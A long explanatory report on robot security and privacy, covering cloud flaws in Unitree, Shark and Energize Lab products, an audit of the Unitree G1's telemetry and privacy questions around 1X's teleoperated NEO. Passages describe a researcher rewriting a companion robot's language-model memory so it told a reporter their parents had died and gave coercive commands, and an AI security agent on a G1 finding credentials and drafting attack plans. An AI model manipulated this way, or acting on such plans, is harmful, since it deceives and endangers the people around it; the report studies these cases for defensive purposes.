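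Axios calls the flaw critical, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) gives it a medium score of 6.6 out of 10. The lower rating is based on the assumption that an attacker needs a privileged key that is hard to get, which was fair only until someone outside the company had the key.

A researcher warned Unitree on Twitter in December 2023 that the dog might contain a backdoor. The key still worked when Makris and Finisterre published on 21 March 2025. AHA! records that Unitree withdrew the key two days later, almost 16 months after the warning. Unitree gives the date as 24 March and says it shut down the whole service on 29 March. The program stays on each dog until the owner disables it.

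### Was it a backdoor?

John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called the Go1 tunnel "an intentional and dangerous breach of our national security". But Makris told Axios he could not say whether Unitree had meant to build a surveillance tool or whether the tunnel was "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming".

Unitree rejects the word "backdoor", arguing in a statement printed in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot* that a backdoor requires concealment and intent. It says it concealed nothing, because anyone could log in with the default password and see the files. It adds that the service existed only to demonstrate remote control to customers, that its website carried terms of use, and that a Go1 is offline unless the owner connects it. Unitree blames hackers for illegally obtaining the key and says that Zhexi's service,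 which issued and stored the key, was responsible for protecting it.

The argument that the program was not concealed is poor. No manual mentioned it, so a buyer would have had to open a terminal on the robot dog's computer, find the program and recognise its purpose.

Unitree has a better case on intent. Makris and Finisterre found an unfinished payment page for the tunnel service and leftover code from an older tunnel program, both typical of an abandoned product. They also asked whether the payment page was an excuse prepared in case someone noticed the tunnel. That is possible, but it would not explain the older code.

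CyberInsider sees a sign of deliberate design in the fact that the tunnel started automatically with the robot. It does show that someone at Unitree installed the program on purpose. It says little about why, because a support tool would have to start automatically too. Evidence can only separate the two explanations if it is much more likely under one than the other, and the most useful evidence is not public:

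- Zhexi's connection logs would show who opened tunnels, when, and to which dogs. Support staff would mostly have connected to customers who had asked for help. Repeated visits to university laboratories that had asked for nothing would point to spying.
- The history of the payment page would show when Unitree built it. A page from 2021, the year the service started, would support the company's account. One added after the warning of December 2023 would look like an excuse.
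- Internal plans, or orders from a government, would settle the matter most directly, but outsiders are unlikely to see them without a court case or a leak.

For comparison, Makris found that Yarbo's robotic lawn mowers and snow blowers allowed remote access, which owners could not switch off in the settings and which survived a factory reset, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* (2026). Every robot had the same root password, and access to one effectively gave access to the whole fleet, according to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026). Fox News reports that roughly 6,000 robots were affected and that Yarbo accepted the core findings.

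*Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor* (Hollister, 2026) reports a co-founder's promise to remove the access and let customers choose whether to install it. Yarbo's access was deliberate and harder to remove than the Go1's, but nobody has produced evidence that the company used it to spy. A maker can deliberately build access into its robots for an ordinary commercial reason.

On the public evidence, Unitree deliberately installed the Go1 tunnel, didn't tell owners about it, protected it badly and left it open after a warning, which amounts to negligence. There is no evidence that Unitree used the tunnel to watch anyone, but this can't be ruled out without the logs. Unitree's motive doesn't change what an intruder with the key could do, but it helps predict what the company will do next, since a careless company can learn to check its servers, while a malicious one would hide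 its next tunnel better.

### Any G1 on the internet, December 2025

Unitree says its humanoids, the G1 and H1, never used the Go1's tunnel service. They have their own connection to the company's cloud. In December 2025, the Darknavy team reported a flaw in that connection at 39C3, a hacker congress in Hamburg. According to the talk's abstract, the flaw let the team "take over any Unitree G1 robot connected to the Internet".

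A flaw in the cloud service let the team reach a robot that belonged to someone else, and a second flaw, in the robot's language-model agent, then gave them root access. According to heise online, the password for remote access could often be worked out from the serial number. The abstract lists the results as full control of the robot's computer, live video and use of the speaker. The list does not include walking, but someone with root access could probably make the G1 walk by sending its motion service the same messages that a developer's program does.

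This is the only one of the five companies' cases that involves a humanoid, and it is the least documented. The team does not say how many robots it took over through the cloud. "Any G1" is a reasonable inference from how the server behaved, because a server that skips the ownership check for one robot will probably skip it for all of them. Separate regional servers or older firmware that responds differently could still limit the attack. The abstract is also inconsistent about the scope, since another passage says "any Unitree robot".

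Unitree had sold 5,632 humanoids of all models by the end of 2025, so the flaw exposed at most that many G1s, and only those that were switched on and online.

Neither the abstract nor heise online gives a date for a repair. Unitree may have fixed the flaw before the talk, as companies often do when researchers warn them in advance. However, at the start of July 2026, six months later, Unitree's cloud still lacked the ownership check whose absence made UniBLEed possible. Either Unitree had not fixed the flaw that Darknavy found, or it had fixed that one and missed a similar one.

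### Shark's vacuum certificates, July 2026

A researcher who calls himself tokay0 opened his own Shark robot vacuum and copied its certificate, the file that identifies it to the maker's cloud on Amazon Web Services (AWS). SharkNinja, the maker, had not limited the certificate's permissions to that one vacuum, so he could use it to listen to the messages of other Shark vacuums in the same AWS region and send them commands that ran with root access.

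He bought a second vacuum of a different model as a target, took control of it through the cloud and watched its camera feed while it drove around. On models with the right hardware, an intruder could also read the map of the house and the Wi-Fi password.

The second vacuum had firmware several years newer and a certificate with the correct limits, but it still obeyed commands sent with the first vacuum's certificate. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) therefore distinguishes vacuums whose certificates can be used to attack others from vacuums that can be attacked. One certificate without the correct limits was enough to put the other vacuums in its region at risk. SharkNinja had apparently begun to issue correct certificates at some point without replacing the old ones.

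Over 24 hours, tokay0 counted 1,517,605 serial numbers in just one region. Of these vacuums, 673,816 (44%) sent a reply that he takes as confirmation that they would run such commands. He took over only his own. The number of replies is good evidence of how many machines could have been vulnerable, and better than a sales total, because each reply was a sign that the vacuum had the weakness.

SharkNinja received the details on 11 March 2026 and acknowledged them the next day. In late April it said they were under review, but it then missed its own 10 July deadline for setting a repair date. On 13 July tokay0 published his method without the scripts, and the company repaired the flaw a week later. SharkNinja says it has "completely addressed" the problem, and Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had exploited the flaw.

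Edwin Shuttleworth of the security firm Finite State calls the Shark robot vacuum vulnerability a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure" (Rogerson, 2026, *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*). It was avoidable, because AWS sells an auditing service that checks for this kind of permission and rates it critical.

### Energize Lab's talking robots, October 2026

On a trip to Japan in the summer of 2026, Azdoufal bought an Eiliko, a palm-sized companion robot from the Chinese company Energize Lab. The robot sends what its owner says to servers in Beijing, where Alibaba's language model Qwen generates an answer. Some of those servers did not require a login, according to Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats*. Energize Lab had thus left out authentication as well as the ownership check.

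The Verge published the investigation in October. TechSpot's summary, *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), reports that Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from about 68,000 robots, apparently every one in use. Cybernews, working from Azdoufal's report, gives 8.3 million conversations. The two counts may come from different dates or product lines.

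The servers also held user profiles with names, birthdays, family relationships and personality traits. More than 31,000 belonged to children, a figure that covers only the United States, according to Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé*. One record described a 52-year-old woman as isolated and slow to trust her family, information that would be useful to a swindler. Azdoufal searched the database for "suicide" and found passages in which users asked about death.

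A reporter from The Verge bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes. Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. He then altered the robot's memory and how its language model responded, and the robot told the reporter that their parents had died in a car accident. It still warned against getting into a stranger's car. In a later test, the robot gave sexually explicit and coercive commands.

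Azdoufal could search the conversations, which is direct evidence that they were exposed. His evidence for control of the fleet is less direct. He changed the behaviour of the reporter's robot and a few test devices, and says an attacker could have done the same to all 68,000 at once. That is likely if they all took their instructions from the same open servers. His tests changed what the robot said but did not move its body.

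*Исследователь взломал систему роботов Eiliko, получив доступ к 13 млн разговоров* (2026) reports that The Verge tried for more than a month to reach Energize Lab, writing to ten email addresses. The company did not reply before publication. It later apologised, closed outside access, disabled the interface for changing the robot's answers and suspended long-term memory, according to TGRT Haber's *Sevimli yüzün arkasında büyük tehlike*.

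Those repairs may have come too late. Cybernews reports that Azdoufal found signs that hackers had already broken into one of the company's servers. This doesn't show that they took conversations or accessed any robots, but it is more evidence of a real intruder than any of the other cases has produced.

### How much this says about humanoids

The G1 resembles these cheaper machines in several ways. It uses MQTT, as the Romo does, and sends its video through a relay server. Unitree's cloud, like Shark's and DJI's, lacked an ownership check. The G1 also sends conversations to an outside language model, so someone who could rewrite that model's instructions on the server might change how the robot behaves, as Azdoufal did with the Eiliko. On a humanoid, that could affect its actions as well as its speech, but nobody has demonstrated this through a humanoid maker's cloud.

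The Yarbo lawn mower is the best evidence that a person can get hurt. Hollister, a journalist at The Verge, writes that one ran him over during the investigation. Unlike a mower, a G1 has to balance, but it does this by itself, so an intruder would only need to tell it where to walk. A slow internet connection would make precise movements difficult but would not prevent a collision.

These cases do not show that other humanoid makers have the same flaw. These researchers did not test the servers of AgiBot or UBTECH, which together shipped almost half of the world's humanoids in the third quarter of 2026. Vacuums and toys get more attention from researchers partly because two of them cost a few hundred dollars, while two G1s cost at least $27,000. Companies of very different sizes have made this mistake, in the United States as well as China, so it would be surprising if every humanoid maker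 other than Unitree had avoided it. A buyer cannot find out which makers avoided it.

### One repair for every owner

A maker can protect all its robots at once through the same central servers that expose them to attack. Unitree disabled the Go1 tunnel by changing one key, and SharkNinja fixed its vulnerability without asking owners to install anything.

| Case | Robots tested | Robots thought to be exposed | Time from warning to repair | Time from publication to repair |
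|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 | The researchers' own | 1,919 over several years, two active in March 2025 | Almost 16 months | Two or three days |
| G1, 39C3 | Not stated | Every G1 online, fewer than 5,632 | Not public | Not public |
| Shark | Two | 673,816 in one region | 131 days | Seven days |
| Eiliko | One reporter's and a few others | About 68,000 | More than a month | Date not public |

The companies could evidently act quickly, but in the two cases with full dates they did so only once the flaw was public. As a rough estimate, if a repair needs new firmware and half of the remaining owners install it every 30 days, the average robot stays exposed for about 43 days after the release (30 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). A cloud repair avoids those 43 days, but SharkNinja took 131 days to make one, about three times as long as the time it saved. Many owners of robot vacuums probably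 never update, in which case a cloud repair would prevent more exposure than this estimate includes.

A maker can also use its servers to detect an attack. If it monitors them, it can easily spot one vacuum requesting the messages of a million others. SharkNinja apparently did not monitor for this, or did not act on it, since tokay0 listened for 24 hours.

Fixing a flaw in the maker's cloud does not recover conversations that an intruder has already copied. A program planted with root access can also survive the fix, as with UniPwn, so the maker would have to inspect or reinstall the software on each machine. Owners find it hard to confirm that the cloud has been fixed, because there is no version number to look up. Shark's flaw had no CVE entry when tokay0 published his findings, and by his account the company questioned whether one was appropriate.

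Until the maker acts, an owner can only take the robot offline. How much the robot can still do then depends on how much of it runs in the cloud. A Shark vacuum loses its app, schedule and maps but still cleans the floor. An Eiliko can no longer hold a conversation, which is the main reason to buy one. A G1 can still walk under its handheld controller, but the controller uses the radio link that Darknavy's team hijacked and that Unitree cannot repair on existing robots.

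## What a robot sends to its maker

The researchers who broke into these cloud services used connections that makers had built for their own purposes. The makers themselves receive telemetry automatically whenever a robot is online. The most detailed public measurements of a humanoid's telemetry come from one audit of Unitree's G1, and news reports have often exaggerated its findings.

### Why makers collect data

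The most ordinary reason for a robot to send data to its maker is repair. A joint that runs hot, or a battery cell that drains faster than its neighbours, is often the first sign of a fault. A Unitree phone app shows a G1's live status, temperatures and alarms for this purpose. A maker that receives the same readings from thousands of robots can learn which part tends to fail and after how many hours. The maker also needs to know which software a robot runs before sending an update, and whether the robot still works afterwards.

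Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice* describes such a system for Spot, a four-legged robot. Spot automatically reports its serial number, how far it has walked, how often it has fallen and how the points on its maps connect. Images, sound and detailed 3D scans go only into separate service logs, which the owner can choose to send. Owners can read the automatic reports and can switch them off on the Enterprise version, but not on the Explorer.

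Speech data is more sensitive because it records what people say. UBTECH's *AI Wukong Robot Privacy Policy* states that the robot sends voice data to Alibaba's cloud for speech recognition. Encryption protects the recording in transit, but the recognition service still needs the unencrypted audio. The same applies to images. *Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* (2026), a survey, cites research in which a robot that sent images out for object detection exposed more of the scene than the task required.

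Makers also need examples of movement to train vision-language-action models. In its share prospectus, Unitree (2026) earmarked about $279 million, nearly half the total for its four planned projects, for AI models and the "large-scale real data sets" used to train them. Unitree does not say in the prospectus that customers' robots will supply the data.

### How Alias Robotics read the G1's messages

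Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who mapped the G1's software, founded Alias Robotics, a robot security company in the Basque Country. In September 2025 he published the company's audit of what the robot sends out. He then published a shorter paper with Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre that also covers the Bluetooth flaw behind UniPwn.

The G1 encrypts its telemetry with TLS 1.3, a current version of the standard that protects online banking. Someone who records the Wi-Fi traffic can see how much data leaves and where it goes, but cannot read it. Mayoral-Vilches had root access to his own robot, so he could read the messages before the robot encrypted them. He attached a probe to the encryption library function that receives the readable text, and copied the text from there.

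This method is strong because it records what the program sent without breaking the encryption. However, it captures only the data that passes through that function while the probe is running. The capture lasted ten minutes, on 9 September 2025.

Two of the robot's services, one that reports its state and one that manages updates, connected to outside servers within five seconds of start-up and reconnected automatically after an interruption. The robot was set to send a report every five minutes. Each report was 4.5 to 4.6 kilobytes, about as much text as two printed pages.

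The reports listed the voltage of each battery cell, the robot's tilt and heading, and the position and temperature of its joint motors. They also listed which programs were running and how much processing power, memory and storage was in use. The report printed in the audit shows a battery at 44%.

### What the sensors could have supplied

The summary of the longer report lists audio and visual data among what the G1 sends to outside servers, but the decrypted messages do not support that.

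| Data | Reported in the decrypted messages | Available inside the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Battery, joints, tilt and heading | Yes | Yes |
| Running programs, processor and memory use | Yes | Yes |
| Sound | No | Microphones, always on |
| Video and depth | No | Camera, 15 frames a second at full HD |
| 3D scans and maps | No | Lidar |
| Satellite position | No | Receiver |

Mayoral-Vilches found more than 40 streams of data in the robot's internal messaging, including sound, video and lidar scans. He says they were gathered "for potential transmission". But a robot needs internal streams to work. It can't walk around a chair, for example, unless the lidar data reaches the program that plans its path. The data leaves the building only if another program picks up the stream and sends it out.

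The shorter paper more cautiously lists sound, video and spatial data as possible surveillance channels, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that "our limited telemetry inspection didn't allow us to confirm this". They did find that the internal streams are unencrypted, so someone on the same local network could listen in.

Ordinary features of the robot could explain two other findings that look suspicious. The voice service listens continuously without any sign that it is doing so, but a robot that responds to speech has to listen for it. The G1 also contains an Amazon software library that can stream video to the cloud, possibly to support the live video that Unitree's app offers over the internet.

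When people talk to the G1's assistant, the chat connection sends what they say to an outside server, but neither paper reports the contents of that traffic.

### Fifteen gigabytes or 31 megabytes a day

Both papers give data rates of 1.03 megabits per second (Mbps) to one server and 0.39 Mbps to the other, 1.42 Mbps in total. If the robot kept that up all day, it would send:

1,420,000 bits per second × 86,400 seconds ÷ 8 = 15.3 billion bytes

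That is about 15 gigabytes a day, enough for continuous low-resolution video. But the longer report also counts the data sent during the ten-minute capture: 187,378 bytes to the first server and 27,301 to the second. At that rate, the robot would send 31 megabytes a day, about 500 times less.

| Basis of the estimate | Average rate | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Published rates, if sustained | 1.42 Mbps | 15.3 GB |
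| Bytes counted over ten minutes | 0.0029 Mbps | 31 MB |
| One 4.6-kilobyte report every 300 seconds | 0.00012 Mbps | 1.3 MB |

The byte counts are a more credible measure of volume. The higher rates probably describe the speed of a short burst. At 1.03 Mbps, a 4.6-kilobyte message takes 36 milliseconds to send, and the connection can then be idle for minutes. The report calls its figures "delivery rates", a name Linux also uses for a figure it records for each connection, based on the most recent data delivered. A simple mix-up of units is less likely because it would inflate both rates by the same factor, whereas the first is about 410 times too high and the second about 1,070 times.

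Mayoral-Vilches's own numbers show that the connections stayed open all the time, but the robot sent little data through them and sent its reports periodically. This contradicts his conclusion that the byte counts demonstrate "sustained data flows rather than periodic updates".

At one report every five minutes, the robot should send two or three reports in ten minutes, or at most 14 kilobytes, yet the first server received as much data as 40 reports. The count may cover the whole time the connection had been open, which would be about three and a half hours at that rate. Otherwise, the robot sent something else that the audit does not describe.

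The measured volume of data is far too small for continuous video, and an internet call typically uses roughly ten times as much for voice alone. It is large enough for an occasional photo or for text, since a transcript of ten minutes of talk is about nine kilobytes. The measurement covers only two connections over a short period, so the robot could still send video by another route or only on request.

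Unitree can tell from even these small reports when someone uses the robot, and so when someone is probably at home. An outsider who can't decrypt the reports might learn something similar from their timing and size. *Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* cites studies in which encrypted traffic revealed when a robot vacuum was cleaning and what routines the household followed.

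The reports would be nearly useless for training, however. A model learning to pick up a cup needs pictures and joint positions several times a second, and one set of joint positions every five minutes would usually miss the whole movement. Alias Robotics' *Insecure Humanoids* quotes Mayoral-Vilches as saying that the collected data feeds robotics models "at the expense of our privacy". Unitree may well want training data, but the messages he captured aren't evidence that it gets the data this way.

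### Where the data went and what owners knew

Mayoral-Vilches says both servers are in China but does not explain how he located them. Unitree replied on 29 September 2025, in the statement where it promised fixes for UniPwn. Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports the company as saying the servers are in Singapore or in the customer's own country. The G1's settings contain one server name for China and another for everywhere else. That fits Unitree's account somewhat better, although a server's location cannot be determined from its name alone.

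Unitree (2023) says in the privacy policy for its robot-dog app that it stores users' information in China, which supports Alias Robotics's account. Unitree may have moved its servers in the following two years, or may handle data from the G1 differently.

Who can read the data on a server matters more than where the server is, and a company in Hangzhou can read data stored in Singapore. AGIBOT, one of Unitree's main rivals, stores European customers' data from its remote-management software in Europe. Its *AimMaster Privacy Policy* (2026) still allows technicians in China to work with that data in exceptional cases, for example to fix a fault.

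Mayoral-Vilches found no privacy policy for the G1, no request for consent and no way to opt out. If an owner stops the reporting program, the robot's master program restarts it. Unitree says that a robot goes online only after the customer authorises it, and that it may then send basic information such as its serial number and "health status". The company also promised to improve how it manages permissions.

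The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. A new G1 can't send anything over Wi-Fi until someone gives it a password, and "health status" fairly describes most of what the probe recorded. But someone who enters a password to get the app or the voice assistant working has no reason to expect the robot to report on every joint and program. An owner who had read the robot-dog policy would have had even less reason to expect this, because the policy promised that operation logs would stay on the phone and the robot.

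### How well the findings have held up

Alias Robotics later examined newer versions of Unitree's firmware and app. Its announcement reported minor fixes and said that "periodic telemetry continues to flow" to servers in China. The announcement gives no firmware version or new measurements, so it is evidence that the telemetry continued but not of what it contained.

The company works in robot security, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its announcement presents its own AI security tool, which the European Innovation Council co-funds, as part of the solution. This may explain why the longer report calls the G1 a "trojan horse" and compares buying one to installing a foreign intelligence platform. But the same report gives the G1's security a B+ and calls its design probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot, which suggests that the company wasn't only trying to frighten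 buyers.

CIIRC notes that the public evidence rests mainly on the two Alias Robotics papers and that nobody has replicated it at scale across firmware versions. A university with an EDU robot and root access could repeat the capture in an afternoon. Recording for several days, with the chat connection included, would answer most of the open questions.

Later accounts have repeated the claim, often stating it more strongly. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* states that captured samples show the robot sending sound and video, which the shorter paper could not confirm. A survey, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), refers to "recurrent audio capture to distant servers" and cites earlier work for it. These accounts all rely on the same ten minutes of traffic, so they do not independently confirm the claim. IEEE Spectrum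 more accurately wrote that the telemetry "could potentially include" such data.

Unitree disputes the findings, and as of September 2026 no independent audit of the whole robot had settled the matter, according to Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026), which relies on Tech Times reporting.

In Alias Robotics' *Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe a different robot that sent its location coordinates to its maker without encryption, with upload attempts about two seconds apart. No documented setting let owners switch off its mobile data link. By contrast, the researchers reported no location, sound or pictures in the G1's decrypted messages.

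### Does the telemetry break European law?

Both papers conclude that the G1's telemetry violates Articles 6 and 13 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They state this in a few lines and cite no decision by a regulator or court.

The GDPR applies only to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Reports from a robot in a home are probably personal data, because the robot's serial number can link even a motor temperature to an owner's account, and months of reports would reveal the owner's daily routine. The question is harder for a robot that thirty students share in a laboratory, which is a common arrangement. According to Humanoid Guide, 74% of Unitree's 2025 humanoid sales went to universities, research institutions and individual developers.

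Article 6 requires a legal ground for using personal data, and consent is only one of six. The longer report argues that Unitree broke Article 6 by not asking for consent, but the missing consent does not prove a breach. A company can also use data that it needs to fulfil a contract, or to pursue a legitimate interest that the customer's rights do not outweigh. AGIBOT cites both grounds for using data to improve its products. Unitree could make a reasonable case that it needs to know when a battery overheats, and a weaker case that it needs a list of every running program.

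The argument from Article 13 is better. A company that collects personal data from someone must tell them who is collecting it, why and on what legal ground, who will receive it, and whether it will leave the EU. This duty applies whatever the legal ground. If G1 owners at home received no such notice, Unitree probably broke the rule, and a later statement on social media would not fix that. However, the audit focuses on the robot and does not describe the phone app's sign-up screens, where a notice would normally appear.

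Another EU rule, the ePrivacy Directive, may fit the facts more closely, though the papers don't mention it. It generally requires consent before a company reads information from a user's connected device, even if the information is not personal. It makes an exception for what is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has asked for. If a court treats a humanoid as a connected device, routine fault reports that the owner never requested would be hard to fit into that exception.

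### An AI agent that used the robot as a base

In the second part of the audit, Alias Robotics treated the G1 as a starting point for attacks on other computers. The team installed its AI security agent on the robot's main board and directed it at Unitree's cloud. In this agent, a language model chooses and runs security tools. The robot was useful for this because it already held the files it uses to identify itself to Unitree's servers.

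The agent completed the exploratory work, listing the robot's live connections and finding a private key that any program on the robot could read. It also found that the chat software did not verify the server's identity, so someone positioned between the two could impersonate the server.

The agent had much less success getting into the servers. The message server rejected a login without credentials, and the conversation server dropped the connection. The agent then prepared a login with the robot's own credentials, but the team decided on ethical grounds not to send it. The agent also drew up a plan for false telemetry, hijacked video and malicious updates, but did not carry out any of it.

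The experiment shows that an agent can run on a humanoid and find weaknesses from there. It does not show that Unitree's servers would have accepted the stolen credentials, or that those credentials would have given access to anything beyond the one robot. The papers also don't report how much help the agent needed from people. The longer report nevertheless calls the experiment a "successful weaponization" of the G1.

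The agent started with full control of the robot, whereas a real attacker would first need a way in, such as the Bluetooth flaw. The easiest targets after that might be the owner's other devices. An office printer or file server often trusts machines on its own network, and few companies would think to check a reception robot for an intruder. AI agents have become much better at breaking into networks since September 2025, so the limited results of this test are a poor guide to what an agent could do from a hijacked robot now.

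## Human operators in homes and workplaces

Someone who watches through a humanoid and controls it remotely may be doing so at the owner's request. 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, sells this kind of teleoperation as a feature of a home robot. The operator receives far more than the fault reports that a G1 sends out, because steering a robot around a kitchen requires a view of the room.

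1X's robot, NEO, is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body in a knitted suit. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised in *NEO Home Robot* that it would arrive with basic skills such as fetching things and opening the door to guests. If NEO does not know how to do a chore, the owner can book a "1X Expert", an employee who guides the robot through it remotely.

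The first buyers will probably need the experts often. The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO at 1X's headquarters in October 2025, and the robot completed no tasks on its own, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. A person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press test, probably the same one, in which NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Bernt Børnich, 1X's founder and chief executive, has admitted that operators will do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. He has also said NEO would handle most tasks by itself before the end of 2026, though not very well initially.

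It is unclear whether any customer has a NEO at home yet. In April, 1X (2026) announced that its Californian factory had started full production and that the first robots were going to its own laboratory and to "Internal Home Testing". According to SMARTmania, this meant employees' homes. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected the robot in American homes at the end of the year. *1X NEO Review (2026)*, a personal blog post from 9 October (Mchunu, 2026), still described it as available for pre-order. If deliveries have begun since then, the first owners have had the robot for about eight weeks at most. Most of what is publicly known about NEO in use comes from journalists and 1X itself.

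### How a session becomes training data

Børnich, the CEO of 1X, describes the company's training data as a pyramid. The most valuable data, at the top, are recordings of operators stepping in when the robot's own software fails, according to Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*. The company also trains its models on internet videos and on film of people doing chores.

A session turns into a new skill in five steps:

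1. The owner books a session for a chore that NEO cannot do.
2. The operator sees through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and moves the robot's body with a headset and controllers.
3. The system records the camera images together with the movement the operator chose at each moment.
4. 1X trains its model to choose the same movements when it receives similar images.
5. A software update delivers the improved model to NEO robots.

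This method is known as imitation learning. In a simple version, the training program adjusts the model to make the following error as small as possible:

L = Σ<sub>t</sub> ‖π(o<sub>t</sub>, c) − a<sub>t</sub>‖²

Here *o*<sub>t</sub> is the camera image at time *t*, *c* is the instruction, *a*<sub>t</sub> is the operator's movement and π(*o*<sub>t</sub>, *c*) is the movement the model would have made. The program has to go through the same images many times, so the company has to keep the recording. Clumsy sessions can be useful too. Segal (2025), in *1X*, a profile for investors, reports that the model that moves NEO learns from both failed and successful demonstrations.

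Homes are better than factories for collecting data, because every home has different things in different places and people keep moving them. Børnich therefore describes a kind of social contract, in which people who buy NEO in 2026 expect to supply data from their homes.

A rough calculation suggests how much 1X needs the robot to learn. The company says it took reservations for more than 10,000 robots, its first year's production, in five days. If each robot needed an hour of help a week, 1X would need 250 operators working 40 hours a week with no gaps between sessions. At two hours a day, it would need 3,500, and a subscriber would get 60 hours of an employee's time a month for $499, or about $8 an hour, which is well below what an operator in the United States costs.

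Even so, Børnich told the *All-In* podcast that teleoperation will never disappear. When he travels, he attends meetings at the office by controlling a NEO remotely. Makers may therefore keep remote access long after their robots can do household chores on their own.

### What NEO's safeguards protect

1X promises several limits on what an operator can do and see. SMARTmania describes them most fully, and *1X's NEO Home Robot Launches*, an AiNews article written with help from ChatGPT, adds that the owner can end a session at any time.

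| Safeguard | Can the owner check it? | What it leaves visible |
|---|---|---|
| The owner books each session, then admits the operator by voice or phone | Partly. The owner knows about booked sessions but can't rule out others | Everything the cameras see during the session |
| Rings at the robot's ears change colour while an operator is connected | Partly. Anyone in the room can see the colour, but can't tell whether it always changes | Everything, since the light is only a warning |
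| The operator sees people blurred | No, unless 1X shows the owner the operator's picture | The room, letters, screens and anyone the software misses |
| The robot stays out of rooms the owner marks | Partly. The owner can give it a chore in a marked room and see if it refuses | Whatever it can see or hear from the doorway |
| Operators are 1X employees in the United States | No | The same as with any other operator |
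| The owner can stop 1X from using household data to improve the robot | No | The live picture during a session |

An owner with some technical skill could look for unannounced sessions by monitoring traffic on the home router, since live video produces a large, steady flow of data even when encrypted. But 1X's *NEO Home Robot* lists a built-in 5G connection, and video sent over the mobile network would bypass the router. The owner would need a hardware switch or a reliable access log to rule out unannounced sessions.

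Voice approval is convenient for someone with wet hands, but if the robot accepts any voice, a child or a guest could let an operator in. The rings on the robot's ears show when an operator is watching, but they also show the battery level and whether the robot is paying attention, so a visitor has to know what each colour means. Software probably controls the colour, and if so, an intruder with root access could watch without changing it.

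SMARTmania reports that 1X will blur people in the picture, while Ynetnews' *NEO* describes blurring only the faces of people who do not wish to appear. Under the second account, someone would have to tell the system about each visitor.

Blurring software also misses people. Google Cloud's *Person blur guide*, which covers Google's tool rather than 1X's, warns of problems in dark scenes and when an object partly hides someone, and gives a minimum size of about 2% of the camera view. If that means 2% of the width, and the lens covers 180 degrees, an adult's face falls below the limit beyond about 2.4 metres. At that distance, a camera with NEO's resolution would still show the face about 60 pixels wide, enough to recognise a person. 1X's software may do better, but owners cannot check. Stronger blurring could also make the robot less safe, because an operator using it to hand someone a hot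 drink needs to see that person's fingers.

The drawback of marking a room as off limits depends on how 1X has built the feature, and reports differ. SMARTmania reports that the robot never enters such a room, so it can't clean a protected bathroom even when it works alone. Ynetnews describes a ban that applies only under remote control. That would be more useful, but the robot could still carry its cameras into the bathroom when working on its own.

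When NEO works by itself, it sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers to complete a request. The company says this data "isn't stored", but it must store data from the expert sessions it uses for training. Owners can refuse this use at any time and keep a working robot, but refusing after a model has been trained on their recordings will have limited effect. The model doesn't keep each home's data separate, so removing one household's influence would generally mean training it again without that household's recordings.

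Other people may see those recordings later. In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum photographed testers' homes, and gig workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in the pictures to help train the company's software. Some of the workers shared pictures in closed groups on social media, including one of a woman on a toilet. The testers had agreed to the data collection, and iRobot and its labelling contractor both said that the sharing broke their contracts. 1X's promises about operators would not have prevented this leak, because it came from data labellers.

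### What the written terms cover

Most of these promises come from an FAQ and from interviews. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before the launch, is a website policy that covers cookies, payment details and job applications. It does not mention operators, household members, visitors, or video or sound recorded by a robot. It also allows 1X to transfer customers' information in a merger or bankruptcy, which would matter much more if the information included video of people's homes.

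1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) nevertheless require buyers to confirm that they have read and consent to this policy. The terms of sale appear only at the time of purchase, but buyers can cancel and get their $200 back until 14 days after 1X invites them to order, which makes this less unfair by giving them time to read the terms. 1X may have replaced the policy since 2025. It would need to do so before it could fairly claim that an owner had agreed to the recording.

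Until it does, owners mostly have to trust the company's promises. A false promise in an FAQ can still count as deception under US consumer law, but someone has to discover that the company broke it, and owners can't check most of these promises.

### Other people in the home

The person who approves a session is often not the only one at home. A partner, lodger or visiting friend hasn't agreed to it, and a small child is too young to consent. Cleaners and carers are in a harder position because they work in the home and might lose their jobs if they refuse to be on camera. If sessions record sound, the law may require more than the owner's approval. California, where 1X has its headquarters, generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it.

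Owners can also misuse remote access. According to NEO's product page, customers can pilot the robot "from anywhere in the world" with a phone app and a headset. An owner could use this to check whether the stove is off, but also to follow a partner from room to room. Blurring and no-go areas are little help if the person watching controls the settings. A thief who broke into the owner's cloud account might gain the same view.

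1X could reduce this risk by making the ear rings change colour for owners as well as for its employees and letting any adult in the room end a session with a spoken word. Neither change would require the person in the room to have an account.

### How open other makers are

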